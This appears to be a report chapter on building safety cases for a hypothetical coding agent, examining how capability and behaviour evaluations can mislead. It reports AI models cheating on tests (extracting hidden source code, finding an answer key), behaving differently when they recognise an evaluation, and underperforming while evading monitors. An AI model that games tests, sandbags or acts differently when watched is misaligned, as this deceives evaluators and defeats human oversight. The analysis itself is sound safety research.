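Let *e* be the chance that a model succeeds on a test of a task it can do. If testers start out thinking the model is as likely as not to be able to do the task, and it fails, the chance that it can do the task is about 9 per cent when *e* is 0.9 and 33 per cent when *e* is 0.5. A correctly scored success shows that the model can do the task, whatever the value of *e*. Testers need to know *e* only when the model fails, and they cannot work it out from the failure.

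### Weak elicitation

The undercutting defeater here is "Unless the model would have succeeded with better scaffolding or more time".

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on the same day on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions and that people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 per cent with a standard harness (another word for scaffolding), which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a second harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

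The run with the higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, so more spending does not explain the gap. At the "low" setting for reasoning effort, the two harnesses gave 17.5 and 98.0 per cent. ARC Prize publishes both kinds of score because the standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies' models. An inability argument needs the higher score, because nobody outside the test has to use the standard harness.

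Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the same problem. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how the model's low scores had puzzled the company, since it had already solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI found the cause because it wanted a higher score. A company that hopes its model will fail a test of dangerous skills has less reason to investigate a low score.

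Testers can also stop too early. In a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) than published tests usually allow. Increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A larger budget added 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but only 0.3 points on one set of medical conversations and one set of coding tasks, so testers cannot apply one correction to every benchmark. On 71 cybersecurity exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models also tended to do better at large budgets, so a fixed budget may underestimate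 each new generation by more.

To eliminate the defeater, testers would try several kinds of scaffolding, including the one the model's developer recommends, and raise the budget until more of it stops helping. McFadyen and colleagues judge this by the slope of the curve at the budget limit:

*g* = (*y*(limit) − *y*(half the limit)) / log₁₀ 2,

where *y* is the percentage of tasks solved within a given number of tokens and *g* is the gain in points for each tenfold increase. If a model solves 57 per cent of the tasks with 25 million tokens and 60 per cent with 50 million, *g* is about 10, and the testers have not reached the model's limit. McFadyen and colleagues count a gain below 1 point as weak. They also warn that a curve can flatten because of the test's rules, and that the same model might do better with other tools.

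Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify a claim of adequate elicitation when the worry is misuse by outsiders, because evaluators can have more access than any outsider, for example to a version of the model without safety training. When the worry is what the model might do on its own, evaluators would have to elicit close to the model's full capabilities, and Barnett and Thiergart consider it unclear how anyone could show this had been done.

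The company that runs A could make the same mistake with its trials. Suppose it stops each trial task after 1 million tokens, but A may use 10 million in network N. In the trials, A attempts a forbidden change in 1 task out of 200. In use, 1 task in 10 goes past the first million tokens, and in 1 in 10 of those A attempts a forbidden change after that point, perhaps because the permitted approaches have failed. This adds 1 attempt per 100 tasks, which triples the rate of attempts. If the barriers let through 1 attempt in 50, there is about 1 violation per 3,300 tasks. The company could either run its trials with the 10-million-token limit or limit A to 1 million tokens per task in network N.

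The case has to describe the test set-up used. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim without its elicitation method is really a claim about a test configuration.

### Scoring rules

A score can also depend on how testers classify awkward results, such as cheating. The corresponding undermining defeater is "But the result changes if testers count cheating differently".

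METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffolding. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

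| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model would have failed an honest attempt |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model cheats as often on tasks it can solve as on tasks it cannot |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable | The model would have succeeded honestly |

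None of the assumptions is reliable, and METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far beyond other leading models on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its post before publication, although it says the review changed none of its conclusions. A reviewer of a safety case would want to know about OpenAI's role in both the evidence and the publication.

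The cautious choice for an inability argument is to count cheating as success, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. For a claim about behaviour, cheating is itself evidence, since a model that breaks the rules of a test to finish a task may also break rules in deployment.

The company can eliminate the defeater by fixing the scoring rule before the trials and showing that its conclusion is the same under every reasonable alternative. If the conclusion changes under any of them, the testers have to close the loophole and run the tasks again. Suppose A completes 46,050 tasks and, in ten of them, creates a temporary file in somebody else's repository and deletes it before finishing. A scorer who compares the repositories before and after each task would report no violations. A scorer who reads the log would report ten, a rate of 1 in 4,605. The second scorer is right,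 because a change that A later reverses still counts as a violation.

### A suite with no hard tasks

If a model completes every task in a test suite, testers know that its limit is above the hardest task, but not how far above. The defeater "Unless the model can do tasks harder than any in the suite" undercuts any claim that puts an upper limit on the model's ability.

METR's highest estimate for Sol is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. Excluding the cheating attempts also made the estimate unreliable, because it left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The resulting confidence interval, from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work), is too wide to set a useful bound. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which leaves almost nothing more for that benchmark to measure.

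A levelled-off curve does not show whether the model or the test suite has reached its limit. McFadyen and colleagues include a 32-step cybersecurity exercise in which two of the five models stopped improving before the budget ran out. One was the oldest, which probably could not get any further. The other was the newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had already completed a large share of the steps. Only a plateau caused by the model's own limit can support an inability argument.

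Once testers have dealt with the doubts about elicitation, they can eliminate the defeater by adding harder tasks until the model fails most of them. A company that cannot do this can narrow its claim instead. If A's longest trial task took four hours, the company could limit A to tasks of four hours or less in network N. That would be much cheaper than building trials that last for days.

### Awareness of being tested

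A model's behaviour may depend on whether its input looks like a test. The defeater "Unless the agent behaves differently when it recognises a trial" undercuts the inference from the agent's behaviour in the trials to its behaviour in network N.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published a study of training models not to scheme. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Training reduced the covert behaviour that testers observed, but it also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from models recognising the test. When the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test, covert behaviour increased, and when they introduced such reasoning, it decreased. This is stronger evidence than a correlation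 because the researchers altered the reasoning directly.

Models that recognise a test do not always say so in their written reasoning. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to look for this unstated recognition. One copy of the model turns the original model's internal activity into text, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activity from that text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which favours text that carries real information. The method found signs of test recognition on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. It also found signs 16 per cent of the time in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, although Claude never stated any suspicion. The figure was below 1 per cent for real conversations with users who had agreed to share their data.

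Anthropic warns that the explanations can be wrong and sometimes invent details, so it reads them for themes and looks for independent confirmation. Ordinary conversations also differ from coding tests in many ways, and the type of work may explain part of the gap. Still, the destructive-coding result is a problem for A's case, because its trials also test whether a coding agent damages files.

In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of how safely models control robots, models suspected a test in 6 per cent of hazardous tasks that involved continuous control of a robot and 19 per cent of those that involved a single exchange, counting only tasks where their reasoning was visible. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, accounted for most of the cases. It acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39 per cent of the others. The other two open-weight models (models that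 anyone can download) also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. But in one episode a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated evaluation, guessed that the evaluators wanted it to carry out a dangerous pour, and did so. *SayDo* found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes, so a company cannot correct for it by adding a fixed margin.

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions like real use. They claim only that test conditions can change a model's output, not that models are aware in any philosophical sense. In their worked example, testers see scheming in 5 per cent of runs, and the safety claim allows up to 10 per cent. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25 per cent, so the claim is false even though the test appeared to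 support it.

An average over all runs cannot show whether a model behaves differently when a run looks like a test. Suppose that half of the runs look like tests and half look like real use. A model that shows a behaviour in every test-like run and never in the others has the same average as a model that shows it half the time in both. The results can still support a claim that the model can do X, because one demonstration under any conditions is enough. They support a claim that the rate of a behaviour stays below a limit only if the behaviour is at least as likely under test conditions as in real use.

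To eliminate the defeater, the company would have to make trials and real work hard to tell apart, then check that A behaves the same way in both. It could replay past tasks from network N, with their original wording and untidy repositories, and compare the results with closely monitored early use. Violations are too rare for this comparison, because telling a rate of 1 in 10,000 from one three times as high, with the usual statistical standards, would require about 78,000 tasks in each setting. Attempts are more common. If A makes them in 1 in 200 tasks in the trials and 3 in 200 in use, about 1,550 tasks in each setting would be enough. If nobody can construct realistic conditions, Vishwarupe and colleagues treat the effect on the claim as undetermined.

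### Deliberate underperformance

A model may also do worse on a test than it could, which is called sandbagging. The matching defeater is "Unless the model withheld what it can do". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in adversarial tests, Astra could underperform without its monitors detecting it. OpenAI had mostly instructed the model to evade monitoring in such tests, so the result shows that Astra can hide underperformance, not that it tends to.

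One check for deliberate underperformance comes from the tests psychologists use to detect faked memory loss and similar symptoms. Someone who does not know the answers to a multiple-choice test should score about as well as a guesser, so someone who scores much worse must know many of the answers in order to avoid them. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser scores 15 or less only about 1 per cent of the time. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this check on small language models instructed to do badly. The models tended to favour certain positions among the options rather than avoid the right answers. A model that always picks option B gets about a quarter of the questions right, as a guesser would, so the check does not catch it.

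A more direct approach is to train the model on the tested skill and see whether its score jumps. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reviews work in which researchers build models that show a skill only when the input contains a password, then try to recover the skill without it. Because the researchers know the skill is there, they can check whether their methods find it. The same review reports that detectors that read a model's internal activity generalise poorly across different kinds of deception. Success on locked models reduces the doubt but doesn't eliminate it, because the same method might not recover a skill that a model withholds for its own reasons.

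Nobody disputes A's coding skill, so sandbagging matters mainly if the company relies on an inability argument from the model's supplier, such as the claim that the model is not skilled enough to find unknown flaws in a permission system.

### Proxy tasks that miss the capability

Evaluators can seldom test a dangerous task itself, so they test a proxy task and infer from a model's failure there that it can't do the dangerous one. The undercutting defeater is "Unless the model can do the dangerous task without being able to do the proxy". According to Barnett and Thiergart, success at the proxy must be *necessary* for success at the dangerous task. If the model could do the dangerous task in a way that avoids the proxy, failing the proxy would not show that the dangerous task is beyond it.

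AI systems have found unexpected ways to pass tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 took BrowseComp, a test of web research. The model inferred from the form of the questions that it was taking a benchmark, guessed which one, then found the answer key and used it. It reached the answers without doing the research the test was meant to measure. A dangerous task may have a similar shortcut. Sol's early scores on ARC-AGI-3 could also have misled people. Anyone who thought advanced reasoning required solving those puzzles would have wrongly concluded that Sol lacked it, although the model had already solved open mathematical problems.

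Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify a proxy for misuse if they understand the threat as well as the attackers do, but see no clear way to justify one for a model acting on its own, which might cause harm in ways no person would choose.

Evaluators can look for counterexamples by running many models on the proxy and on the closest safe version of the full task. If one model fails the proxy but succeeds at the fuller task, passing the proxy is not necessary for that task. If no model does this, the defeater is weaker, but a later model may find a new route. The company that runs A can often test the behavior itself, as it does with harmless test writes to protected repositories, so it needs no proxy for that part of the case.

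### Arbitrary thresholds and thin human baselines

Even a good measurement supports a claim only relative to a threshold, and a threshold can be little more than a convention, as RobotCorp's 1 in 10,000 was. The defeater is "Unless a system below the threshold can still cause the harm". METR's usual time horizon describes tasks that a model completes half the time. This is a reasonable way to follow progress, but an attacker who can try again does not need a model that reliable. A model with a 10 per cent chance of success per attempt has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

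Rules for excluding lucky successes have the same effect. To exclude flukes, McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five runs. An inability case that used this rule would leave out a dangerous task that the model had completed in only one run.

Some thresholds refer to human performance, which adds the undermining defeater "But the human score comes from too few people, or from the wrong ones". ARC Prize has a fairly solid baseline. It tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for puzzle skill, and took the median number of actions among the players who completed each level. Astra used fewer actions than this on 96 per cent of levels, so on those levels it was more efficient than the typical successful player from the public, but this is little evidence of how it compares with experts. ARC Prize also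 tested Astra in a set-up where it could write and run its own code. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

A human baseline for a dangerous skill requires specialists, who are harder to recruit than other participants. If eight specialists try a task and four succeed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for specialists' success rate runs from about 16 to 84 per cent. If a model succeeds 40 per cent of the time, a report that it is "below expert level" then has almost no support.

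To eliminate these defeaters, the company would first work out what success rate, over how many attempts, would produce an unacceptable result, and set the threshold below that. If it uses a human baseline, it should compare the model with the lower end of the baseline's interval and give people and the model the same time and tools. If nobody can derive a threshold, the company can at least show that its conclusion would hold if the threshold were half as high.

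### Flawed items and graders

An automatic grader may reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. This gives the undermining defeater "But the grader marks some answers wrongly".

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows how common such errors can be. Three engineers had already reviewed each of the benchmark's 500 coding problems, which come from open-source projects, to remove faulty ones. OpenAI then audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers checking each, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. Most of the flawed tests either required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a particular function name, or checked for features that the problem description never mentioned.

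That is about 82 of the 500 problems. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent. The best models had already scored 80.9 per cent, so in that case a reader who thought they could still gain 19 points would have badly underestimated them.

OpenAI also found that every leading model it checked had seen some of the problems or solutions in training, which raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For an inability argument, an inflated capability score errs on the safe side. Seeing a behaviour test in training can make a model look safer than it is, because it may have learned the expected response without being any safer elsewhere.

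OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that reject good solutions, and others have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. An automated review with a final human check found weak tests in 4.1 per cent of tasks, and engineers working separately found them in 9.4 per cent. An audit of failures alone would tend to miss weak tests, because an incomplete fix that passes is recorded as a success.

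The company needs to audit the program that counts A's violations in the same way. Engineers could plant known violations among the trial tasks and see how many the program reports. If it reports only 7 in 10, a clean run of 46,050 tasks no longer supports the bound at the 99 per cent level, and the company would need a clean run of about 65,800.

### Publishing the assumptions

Every defeater for a test denies something the test's users assumed. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to state these assumptions, and they list ten, though they call the list incomplete. Three concern tests of existing models, and the other seven concern forecasts about future models. To make these forecasts, evaluators look for precursor capabilities, which are abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones.

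| Model | Assumption | Barnett and Thiergart's view of whether anyone can justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing | Evaluators have considered every relevant way to cause harm | Perhaps for misuse; much harder for autonomous systems |
| Existing | The proxy tasks are a good measure of the dangerous tasks | Perhaps for misuse; unclear for autonomous systems |
| Existing | Evaluators have brought out the model's full capabilities | Perhaps for misuse; unclear for autonomous systems |
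| Future | Evaluators have considered the threats that the next models could pose | Not yet for misuse; not feasible for autonomous systems |
| Future | The proxy tasks are a good measure of the precursor capabilities | As for existing models |
| Future | The dangerous capabilities cannot appear without the precursors | Not rigorously at present |
| Future | Evaluators have brought out the precursor capabilities | As for existing models |
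| Future | Enough additional computing power separates the precursors from the dangerous capabilities for evaluators to notice in time | Not robustly, since nobody can predict the gap |
| Future | Evaluators track everything that makes models more capable | Possibly, if developers report honestly |
| Future | Forecasts from the tests are accurate | Only with a track record, which does not exist yet |

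Under Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, regulation would require developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests, except where publication would be dangerous, and to defend each one. Outside experts would review the defence. A developer that could not justify the assumptions could still run the tests and learn from them, but could not use them to argue that its system is safe. Development of high-risk systems would stop unless reviewers judged the assumptions very likely to hold. Barnett and Thiergart also say that many of the assumptions cannot be well justified today, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would halt that development now. They accept this consequence, and anyone who rejects it would have to say which assumptions a developer may leave undefended.

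*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a "Validity Case", in which the evidence required depends on the stakes. Assessors weigh uncertainty against the severity of a possible error and whether anyone could reverse it. The provider supplies evidence of what the system can do and where its known limits are, and the organisation that deploys it has to justify using that evidence in its own setting. For agent A, the model's provider would defend the claims about elicitation and sandbagging. The company would defend the claim that its trials resemble the work in network N, which the provider cannot do because it has never seen the repositories.

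## What it takes to eliminate a defeater

By this stage the company may have a hundred defeaters against its claim about agent A. It can't settle them all at once, and settling them in a bad order wastes work. For example, if an engineer spends a month checking the log of forbidden attempts, and a colleague then finds that the company has to replace the permission system, most of that month's work is lost.

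### Deciding which defeater to take first

In the 2025 paper that contains the checklist for cyberattack arguments, Barrett and colleagues propose an order of work. The team starts with defeaters that attack a step of reasoning, because good evidence cannot rescue an argument whose steps don't hold. Next come the defeaters that would force the widest changes to the system or the argument if they turned out to be true, since such changes can invalidate work the team has already done. The team ranks the rest by a score:

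score = (*w*₁ × probability + *w*₂ × impact) / (*w*₃ × effort).

The probability is the team's estimate, before it investigates, of how likely the defeater is to be true. The impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the team refuted the defeater. The effort is a rough judgement of the work involved. Each number lies between 0 and 1. The team chooses the weights in advance, and a team with little money might give effort a larger weight.

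One example is the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-assisted cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. One defeater is that attackers without AI have launched new kinds of attack that went undetected for many weeks. The other is that people under pressure to keep a system online have ignored the procedure for shutting it down. All the numbers are hypothetical.

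| | Undetected attacks | Ignored shutdown procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the defeater is true | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Impact of refuting it | 0.08 (confidence rises from 0.17 to 0.25) | 0.03 (confidence rises from 0.17 to 0.20) |
| Effort | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score, with all weights at 1 | 1.38 | 0.85 |

The team would therefore start with the undetected attacks. Impact hardly affects this choice, since without it the scores would be 1.25 and 0.81. Barrett and colleagues point out the difference in scale and advise teams to check how the ranking changes with the weights. They also admit that the method treats defeaters as independent, although one test may settle two of them, or a repair for one may remove another.

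Another weakness of the formula is that the impact is what the team gains if the defeater is false, while the probability is the chance that it is true. A team that thinks a defeater is 75 per cent likely to be true will probably not get that gain, and might do better to start designing the repair.

The first step of the ranking can also be too strict. "Unless A behaves differently when it recognises a trial" attacks an inference, so it would rank above the doubt about new repositories staying open for a day. The first doubt could take months to investigate, while an administrator could settle much of the second in an afternoon by checking when each repository opened and when it got its permissions. The company should probably start on both.

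### Four ways to remove a doubt

Once the company has picked a defeater, it can narrow the claim so that the defeater no longer applies, change the system, gather evidence that the defeater is false, or prove that it cannot happen. The table shows each option for the invented doubt about new repositories.

| Route | What the company does | Main cost | How a false elimination shows |
|---|---|---|---|
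| Narrow the claim | Excludes changes to repositories in their first day in network N | The claim covers less | A damages a new repository and the claim is still true |
| Change the system | Keeps each new repository closed until the overnight job has set its permissions | Engineering time, and new tests of everything the change affects | An administrator opens one early, or the evidence in the case is older than the change |
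| Gather evidence | Measures how long new repositories stay open and how often A strays into them | Time and trial tasks | The evidence would have looked much the same if the defeater were true |
| Prove it impossible | Proves that the permission system refuses every write to a repository without permissions | Specialist work on a part simple enough to analyse | The proof is correct, but the real system differs from the one in the proof |

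A company can narrow the claim by changing one sentence, so a company in a hurry will be tempted to do it too often. Narrowing is reasonable if the company also stops doing whatever the claim no longer covers, for example by pausing A while administrators move repositories. If A keeps working as before, the risk remains in the network even though the company's document no longer addresses it.

A company that changes the system to eliminate a defeater has usually accepted that the defeater was true. The record should show the defeater as sustained for the old permission system and eliminated for the new one, with the date of the change, because evidence from before that date may no longer count. The company also needs to search for new defeaters that the change introduces. For example, keeping new repositories closed overnight gives administrators a reason to bypass the rule when someone needs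 a repository urgently.

### What a test measured and what it means

*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) separates two claims that people often conflate when they rely on evidence. The first is about "something measured", such as "the program reported no violations in 30,000 trial tasks". The second is about "something useful", such as "A's violation rate in network N is at most 1 in 10,000". Inferring the second from the first requires a theory of testing, and the case has to justify using that theory here.

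Their example comes from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to put armour on its planes. Planes that returned from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to show that the fuselage needed armour. But these planes had all survived, so their holes showed where a plane could be hit and still fly home. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended armour where the returning planes had fewer holes, because planes hit there were less likely to come back.

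The company could make the same mistake with A. Suppose its log keeps only the tasks that finished normally, and a forbidden change often crashes the task. The log's entries would then be accurate, but they would show no violations because the tasks with violations were missing.

Separating the claims also shows which part of the argument each doubt affects. Doubts about whether the company tested the real agent, counted violations correctly and followed a sound procedure concern the measured claim. Doubts about whether the trials resembled the work in network N concern the inference from the measured claim to the useful claim.

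### How much a piece of evidence counts

A reviewer who is 95 per cent confident in a claim after seeing some evidence may have been 95 per cent confident before. To judge the evidence itself, Bloomfield and Rushby use confirmation measures, which express how far evidence supports a claim rather than how likely the claim is. One is due to the statistician I. J. Good, who developed it with Alan Turing while breaking codes in the war:

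Good(C, E) = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)].

P(E | C) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E | not C) is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. The fraction inside the logarithm is the likelihood ratio. The odds on the claim after seeing the evidence are the odds before, multiplied by this ratio. If the evidence is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the odds stay the same.

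To use the measure, the person offering the evidence has to ask how easily it could have turned up if the claim were false. Sometimes evidence that looks favourable counts against the claim. Good's example compares two possible worlds. One has 100 black ravens, no other ravens and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird picked at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world as in the first, so picking one is evidence against "all ravens are black".

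Something similar can happen with agent A. Suppose its barriers let through 1 forbidden attempt in 50, and A makes an attempt in either 1 task out of 1,000 or 1 out of 100. The violation rate is 1 in 50,000 in the first case, which is within the bound, and 1 in 5,000 in the second, which is not. An engineer looks at one random task and finds that the permission system refused an attempt. Although the barrier worked, the refusal is evidence against the bound because it is ten times as likely if the bound is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore one tenth, and Good's measure, with logarithms to base 10, is −1.

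Bloomfield and Rushby prefer numbers but do not require them. They accept a written justification that considers how well the evidence separates the claim from its alternatives, and they advise against using a fixed threshold on any measure as a rigid test. Their caution makes sense, since somebody has to estimate P(E | not C), the probability of the evidence if the claim is false, by judgement. Trying several values still shows which judgement matters most.

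### The most that clean trials can show

Testers have a rule of thumb for a record with no failures, the 3/*n* rule. The formula for a clean run, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is roughly e^(−*np*) when the violation rate *p* is small. Setting this to 5 per cent gives *np* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. After *n* clean tasks, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/*n*. With 30,000 clean tasks, the limit is 1 in 10,000, the figure in the claim about A. (The 46,050 tasks that the company needed earlier were for 99 per cent, where 3 becomes 4.6.)

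The rule assumes that the trial tasks represent A's work in network N. If they do, every further clean task makes a false bound less plausible, and the likelihood ratio can grow without limit. But suppose reviewers think that, if the bound is false in use, there is a 10 per cent chance that the trials could never have shown it, perhaps because the violations come from permission errors that exist only in the real repositories. Then P(E | not C) cannot fall below 0.1, and since P(E | C) is at most 1, the likelihood ratio cannot rise above 10.

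Suppose also that the reviewers began with even odds that the bound was true. The odds after the trials are then at most 10 to 1, a probability of 10/11, or 91 per cent. The table shows how quickly more testing stops helping. For simplicity, it assumes that a clean record is certain if the bound is true, and that if the bound is false the rate is only just above 1 in 10,000.

| Clean trial tasks | Confidence if the trials certainly represent use | Confidence with the 10 per cent doubt |
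|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 73% | 70% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 87% |
| 46,050 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.9% | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | more than 99.9% | 91% |

The last 900,000 tasks make no measurable difference. To get from even odds to 99 per cent, the company would have to reduce the 10 per cent doubt to about 1 per cent, and more of the same trials would not change it.

Reviewers who start out sceptical end up much less confident. If they gave the bound a 1 per cent chance beforehand, a ratio of 10 raises this only to about 9 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the same arithmetic for a medical test that never misses a disease but gives a false positive to 10 per cent of healthy people. If 1 per cent of the population has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 10 per cent chance of having it, but people asked in experiments guess 85 per cent on average. Bloomfield and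 Rushby think these people may be reporting how strongly the test supports the diagnosis, which is reasonable to judge but a different question. A manager who sees 100,000 clean tasks could easily report how strongly they support the bound instead of how likely the bound is to hold.

### Evidence of another kind

Bloomfield and Rushby show why the next piece of evidence should differ from the last. For a claim C that already has evidence E₁, a second piece E₂ changes the probability of C by the factor

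P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

The factor is large when E₂ would surprise someone who knew only E₁, but not someone who also knew that C was true. After 100,000 clean tasks, another 10,000 clean ones would surprise nobody, whether or not the bound holds in network N, so both probabilities on the right are close to 1 and the factor is too. They give the example of following successful tests with static analysis, which examines the program's code without running it.

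For agent A, the company could try harmless writes from A's account to every place in the real network that is not on A's list. Suppose these writes would expose a false bound 90 per cent of the time when the trials have missed it. If all the writes fail, as they should, the odds that the bound holds rise from 10:1 to 100:1, a probability of about 99 per cent.

That calculation assumes that the writes and the trials miss problems independently. If the engineers took their list of forbidden places from the same faulty document that the trial designers used, the writes might miss the problem in half of the cases where the trials missed it. The odds would then rise only to 20 to 1, or 95 per cent.

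The company can also test its evidence by creating the fault on purpose. Engineers could set the wrong permissions on 50 dummy repositories in network N and see whether the daily test writes find them. If the writes find all 50, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of about 6 per cent on the share of such faults that they miss. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then at least about 17, assuming a clean result is certain when there is no fault. If the writes find only half of the planted faults, the ratio is at most 2, and anyone who marked the defeater as eliminated because of a clean result did so too early. The estimate covers only the kinds of fault that the engineers planted.

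### Proof inside a case

Even a mathematical proof, which covers every case without sampling, needs an argument around it, as Goodenough and Weinstock (2015) show in *Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World*. Their schema starts from the claim that a system S has a property P, and attaches the rebutting defeater "Unless there is a counterexample". The evidence against this defeater is a proof that a statement Q holds in M, a model of the system, where Q restates P in the model's terms. The inference rule linking the model to the real system is that if Q holds in M, no counterexample exists in S.

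Three defeaters apply to this part of the case. The proof may have a bug, which would undermine the evidence. The inference from the proof to the system fails if the model is not credible or if Q is not equivalent to P.

They illustrate this with the claim that the longest side of a physical right-angled triangle, with shorter sides of 3 and 4, is 5 units long. The claim defines "is 5" as within 0.02 of 5 with 99 per cent confidence. Pythagoras' theorem proves the length for the ideal triangle, but nobody can measure the real one perfectly. If the two shorter sides are known to within 0.02 and the angle to within 1 degree, each with 99 per cent confidence, the calculated side is within 0.05 of 5 with 99 per cent confidence, but within 0.02 with only 66 per cent, so the measurements don't support the claim even though the theorem is certain.

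Goodenough and Weinstock add that such an analysis shows where to strengthen the case. Here, most of the uncertainty in the long side comes from the angle. If the errors are small, independent and roughly bell-shaped, the error in the angle alone moves the long side by about 0.042, while the errors in the other two sides together move it by 0.02. Measuring those two sides more precisely would hardly help without also measuring the angle more precisely.

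Their second example is closer to agent A. The claim is that an unauthenticated user cannot start an engine, which they define as a failure chance below 1 in 1,000 per attempt with 99 per cent confidence. The proof uses a state machine, a model that lists the states a system can be in and the permitted moves between them, to show that no sequence of moves by an unauthenticated user reaches the state "start engine". A company could make the same kind of proof about the permission system around A, with "write accepted for a place off the list" as the forbidden state. The table lists the defeaters that this proof would leave open.

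| What the proof relies on | Defeater for agent A (invented) | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The tool or person that produced the proof | But the proof tool ignored one branch of the permission code | A second tool that checks the proof independently |
| The specification | Unless the theorem covers edits to files and A can also rename or delete them | A reviewer who compares the theorem with the claim, word by word |
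| The structure of the model | Unless a maintenance account can write without passing through the modelled check | A model that a tool derives from the actual code |
| The conditions in the model | Unless the real system accepts a write when the check takes too long | Measurements of the running system, including when it is overloaded |

The proof can also succeed only because the model contains an error. If the error makes "write accepted" unreachable for everyone, then A cannot reach it either. For the engine, Goodenough and Weinstock would check that every state in the model is reachable, that the model passes internal consistency tests, and that simple facts about it can be proved. They also count failures of the proof on earlier versions in the model's favour, presumably because these show that the method can detect a fault.

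Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, likewise requires any case that uses automated analysis to include evidence that people can trust the tool and that the formal documents mean what their readers think they mean. The limit on the likelihood ratio from clean trials also applies to proofs. If a proof would still have a 10 per cent chance of succeeding when the claim about the real permission system is false, because the model left something out, its likelihood ratio is at most 10.

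Rushby also gives a formula that shows what such confidence is worth alongside testing. Let *q* be the probability that a system has no fault relevant to the claim, and *f* the chance that it fails on a given task if it does have one. Then

chance of failure per task = (1 − *q*) × *f*.

Early regulators of nuclear protection systems seem to have assumed that the system was faulty, which sets *q* to 0, and required enough random testing to show that *f* was below 1 in 1,000. If they had accepted that reviews and analysis made *q* at least 0.9, testing to 1 in 100 would have given the same result with much less testing. For agent A, a *q* of 0.9 would let the company test to 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. By the 3/*n* rule, this takes about 3,000 clean tasks instead of 30,000.

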